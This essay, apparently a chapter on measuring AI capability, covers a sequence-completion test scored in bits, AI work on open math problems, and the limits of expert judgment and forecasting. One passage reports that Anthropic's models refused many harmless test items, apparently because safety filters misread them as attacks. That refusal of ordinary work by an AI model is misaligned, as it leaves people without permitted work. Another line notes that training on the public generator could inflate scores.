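Someone who has seen the five terms doesn't need the whole rule, because the terms already show the three letters and the numbers. Difficulty therefore depends on the cheapest hint that lets Qwen3-14B continue the sequence correctly:

difficulty = min [−log₂ P(hint | terms shown) + log₂(tokens)].

P is the probability that Qwen3-14B gives to the hint after seeing the terms. Tokens are the chunks of text that it processes while working out the continuation. The minimum is over all the hints that work. For the months sequence, Qwen3-14B tried to produce 20 more terms with each of these hints:

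| Hint | Cost in bits | Tokens | Correct terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| "nth month" | 38.4 | 6,000 | 4 |
| "Month names reversed" | 39.5 | 1,792 | 20 |
| "English month names reversed" | 44.2 | 2,496 | 20 |

Of the hints that worked, the third used the fewest bits, so the difficulty is 39.5 + log₂(1,792), or 50.3 bits. Qwen3-14B could not solve the item unaided, but it could confirm that the rule leads to the answer. It certified 51 items this way.

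The formula adapts one that the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed in 1973. If a program tried every possible hint in order of probability, it would reach one rated at 39.5 bits within about 2^39.5 tries. Each extra bit of difficulty doubles the work, and Hernández-Orallo considers this a sound basis for measuring the pace of AI progress.

But the doubling describes a blind search, and the models don't solve these items that way. According to the fitted curve, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solves about half of the items at 160 bits using at most 16,000 tokens, while a blind search would need about 10^48 steps. So the bits may rank the items correctly, but a model that gains 10 bits has not become a thousand times better at anything we can identify.

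### What the 12 models scored

Hernández-Orallo gave the items to 12 models, from the small Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model had three attempts to predict the next five terms of every sequence, and all five had to be right.

| Difficulty in bits | Items | Success, all 12 models | Success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
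| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

Difficulty and success had a rank correlation of −0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.87 to −0.67. Leaving out the tokens term changed this only to −0.78. The number of characters in the original rule correlated with success nearly as strongly, at −0.68. The more elaborate measure had a clearer advantage among the harder half of the items and the six strongest models, where it matters most, with a correlation of −0.48 compared with −0.31 for the character count.

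The models' abilities had a rank correlation of 0.76 with their positions on Epoch's index. Only ten of the models are on that index, so the confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.25 to 0.94. The ten also differ widely in strength, so some agreement was likely anyway, as with SepaRank.

GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success falls to one-third at 190 bits, and the hardest item is at 380. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between them a window for measuring models beyond the current ones. It contains ten items, three of them above 260 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol got 27% of its attempts at the ten right, and all 12 models failed every attempt at five of them. These five are problems that a weak model could certify and much stronger models could not solve, but they are too few to measure how far a future model has advanced.

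### How much depends on the small reference model

Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with two other reference models. The 12 models ranked in nearly the same order under all three reference models, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, but the range at the top was much less stable.

| Reference model | Items certified | Correlation of difficulty with success | GPT-5.6 Sol falls to one-third at | Hardest item | Range above |
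|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | −0.79 | 190 bits | 380 bits | 190 bits |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 38 | −0.72 | 178 bits | 187 bits | 9 bits |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | −0.53 | 283 bits | 190 bits | none |

The months sequence measures 50 bits with Qwen3-14B as the reference model, 114 with Qwen3-8B and 128 with Phi-4-reasoning, because Qwen3-14B needed only a three-word hint while the other two needed the whole rule. A figure in bits therefore means little unless the reference model is named. Using a larger reference model would probably make it possible to certify harder items, but nobody has yet shown how far that would raise the top of the scale.

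Every difficulty estimate is also an upper bound, because a better, untried hint may exist. The hint "Months reversed" would have taken 38.0 bits and would probably have worked. The error can be much larger for harder items. For example, two of the ten hardest have descriptions that spell out lists, such as the chess pieces, and the six strongest models solved them on 78% and 61% of attempts. Further searching for hints had already lowered the estimates for both.

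An item can also be harder than you would expect from its bits. A rule that applies a standard scrambling function to each number takes one line to state, but its output looks random and gives no clue to the rule. The small reference models can't compute such functions unaided, so the test doesn't include these items. It might include them if it used a stronger reference model.

The filter for rival rules has a similar weakness, because it can reject an item only if the pipeline generates the rival rule. In one item with few terms, the filter missed a simpler reading based on a nursery rhyme, and the models failed the item. A model far more able than Gemini 3.6 Flash might find many such readings, and the test would mark answers based on them wrong.

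Sequences are also a narrow kind of task, and these draw mostly on English and Western culture. Fresh items prevent models from memorising answers, but the generator is public, so a developer could train a model on thousands of similar sequences, which might raise its score without improving its other abilities. The ranking also has a more immediate flaw. Anthropic's models refused many of the items, perhaps because their safety filters misclassified the cryptic text as an attack, and a substitute model wrote about two-fifths of the replies credited to Claude Fable 5.1.

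### Open problems in mathematics

The examiner in C-test ONE knows the answer. Nobody knows the answer to an open mathematical problem, but people or programs can still recognise a correct one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* has a set of open problems for which a program can check any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A computer can check a table in seconds at most by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but it can't try every possible table, because the number of them has more than 134,000 digits.

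Most open problems call for a proof, which can be quick or very slow to check. Fortune (2026) reports that in July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, and that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. But Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* describes 30 mathematicians meeting at Harvard to grade AI answers to just ten problems.

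Formal proof checkers such as Lean remove most of this work. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and the program confirms that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The examiner doesn't have to understand the proof. In an extreme case, *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey* (Hutchison, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude for about 41 days to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to the paper, the formal proof has 17 million lines, and the checker's maintainers certified it a day after its release.

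People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, because a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. This is usually much less work than reading the proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a result with a 199-page paper and a nine-line formal statement. However, someone has to write the formal statement first. Of the 57,410 open problems listed on the website Left to Solve, 1,939 (about 3%) have one in Lean.

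### Why fame is not difficulty

To measure the recent wave of results, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992–2025. The annual rate was 16 times that of the best earlier year, when four were resolved. Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of AI results were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

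This is strong evidence that AI systems can solve problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. It is less useful for placing those systems on a scale, because papers often mention a problem when many other results depend on it or when it is old and easy to state. An obscure problem may be harder, or it may be open only because few people have tried it. Some problems listed as open have already been solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" in 20 months, and that some had been solved years earlier. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, as judged by language models, and states that its ranking does not forecast which will be solved next.

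Open problems also depend on one another, unlike the questions in a well-made test. In October OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, including Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers. According to Leech and colleagues, that proof relies on two other new results from the same release. One advance can therefore add several solutions to the count.

A count of successes is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, which means it solved about 9%. OpenAI had earlier published ten results that cost less than $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not reveal how many problems it had spent the same amount on without success. Choosing the list of problems in advance avoids this difficulty, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives this as one reason for its set of open problems.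 METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) considers how quickly problems on older lists, such as Hilbert's, have been solved, but calls this a crude metric.

Each problem works as a test only once, because later models can learn the published solution. A fixed list also runs out. At the rate djbinder found, the remaining 68 problems would last about 13 months, although they are probably harder than the ones solved first.

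### When better judgment looks like error

In many fields, evaluators have neither a hidden rule nor a proof checker, so they rely on expert judgment. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, argues that an AI system better than the experts will then seem wrong wherever it disagrees with them. In 1970, grandmasters could have graded a chess program's moves reliably. By the late 1990s this would have begun to fail, because the moves grandmasters preferred did not always win. Chess engines can test which moves are better by playing one another, but medicine usually has no equivalent test.

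One of Manheim's examples is a model that detects cancers on scans where no doctor can see anything. Suppose doctors find cancer in 100 of 1,000 patients, and another 20 have cancers too small for doctors to see.

| | Patients flagged | Flags that doctors agree with | Cancers found, as later diagnoses show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the doctors | 100 | 100% | 83% |
| Model that finds every cancer | 120 | 83% | 100% |

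The better model looks worse until the 20 patients fall ill and somebody goes back to check. Because the doctors' opinions are used as the answer key, the model loses marks only where its judgment is better than theirs.

A poor model might also flag 20 extra patients, all of them healthy, and get the same 83% agreement, so disagreeing with doctors is no reason to trust a model. Manheim argues that we can't use the experts' labels to distinguish these two models.

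Treatment recommendations are harder to check. If a model recommends a drug that doctors think is dangerous for the patient, they will refuse to prescribe it, and nobody will find out whether it would have worked.

### Waiting for the outcome

Evaluators may be able to test diagnosis without waiting, by running the model on ten-year-old scans and looking up which patients later developed cancer, as long as the model had not seen those records in training. They would need to follow the patients nobody flagged as well as those the model flagged. With new scans, a correct warning can look like a false alarm if doctors act on it and early treatment stops the cancer from developing.

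Testing a model's treatment advice requires an experiment, such as randomly assigning patients to the model's recommendations or to usual care. If the model's advice cut deaths from 10% to 8%, a trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would show which approach is better on average, but not which individual recommendations were right. Doctors would also be unlikely to enrol patients for treatments they consider dangerous, so a trial might leave out the disagreements that concern Manheim most.

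Outcomes can have ceilings too. Manheim says self-driving cars already have fewer accidents than human drivers. But the cars keep to the same speed limits, so accident records don't show whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds.

Forecasting tests judgment on a wide range of subjects without relying on experts' opinions. The answers can't leak because they don't exist yet. The main difficulty is luck. Suppose the best human forecaster gives every event in a set a 70% chance, while an AI system correctly gives half of them an 80% chance and the other half 60%. If the penalty is the squared error, as for solvers in SepaRank, the person's penalty averages 0.21 and the AI system's 0.20. Evaluators would need about 630 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

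Questions about the next few weeks could supply that many answers while the model is still in use, but skill at short-range forecasts may not carry over to ten-year forecasts, whose answers would come too late. Even a perfect forecaster would average 0.20 on this set, because the events are uncertain. For real events, nobody knows the best possible score, so evaluators can't tell how much of a model's error comes from poor judgment and how much from chance.
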